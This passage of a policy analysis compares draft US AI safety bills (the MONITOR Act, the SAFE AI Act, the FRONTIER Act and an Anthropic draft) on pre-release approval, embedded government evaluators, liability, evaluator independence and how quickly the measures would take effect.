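The MONITOR Act applies a lesson from the ranking cases, where agencies spent years proving what Google and Naver had done while the companies kept doing it. If a developer needs approval before release, it must produce the evidence, and delay hurts the company instead of the public. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But approval at release would come too late for an accident during testing, like the Hugging Face breach. The bill also relies on independent organisations, so a lot depends on who selects and pays them.

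The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to bank supervision. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Officials would set the standards, which lending regulators mostly failed to do. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim would not have to be a customer. The regulator could also require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a set level of human oversight, powers that no agency in the earlier cases had.

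The sponsors of the draft AI safety legislation describe it as a minimum standard that states may exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This follows another lesson, that states kept enforcing when federal agencies stopped. The draft does less to limit political control, because the evaluators would answer to a department whose head the president can dismiss.

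CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Those thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's. The larger differences are that Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, and that the government would have to convince a court. Developers could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

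That condition would not have helped with PwC, which would have wanted to keep Facebook as a client even if its fee did not depend on a good report. The requirement to go to court is better justified, because it would protect a developer from a president who wanted to punish it, but it would also slow the government down when a risk was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

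Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted to become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

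The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, evaluators might not begin routine testing until September 2028. A developer that released a new model every four months would have released four by then.
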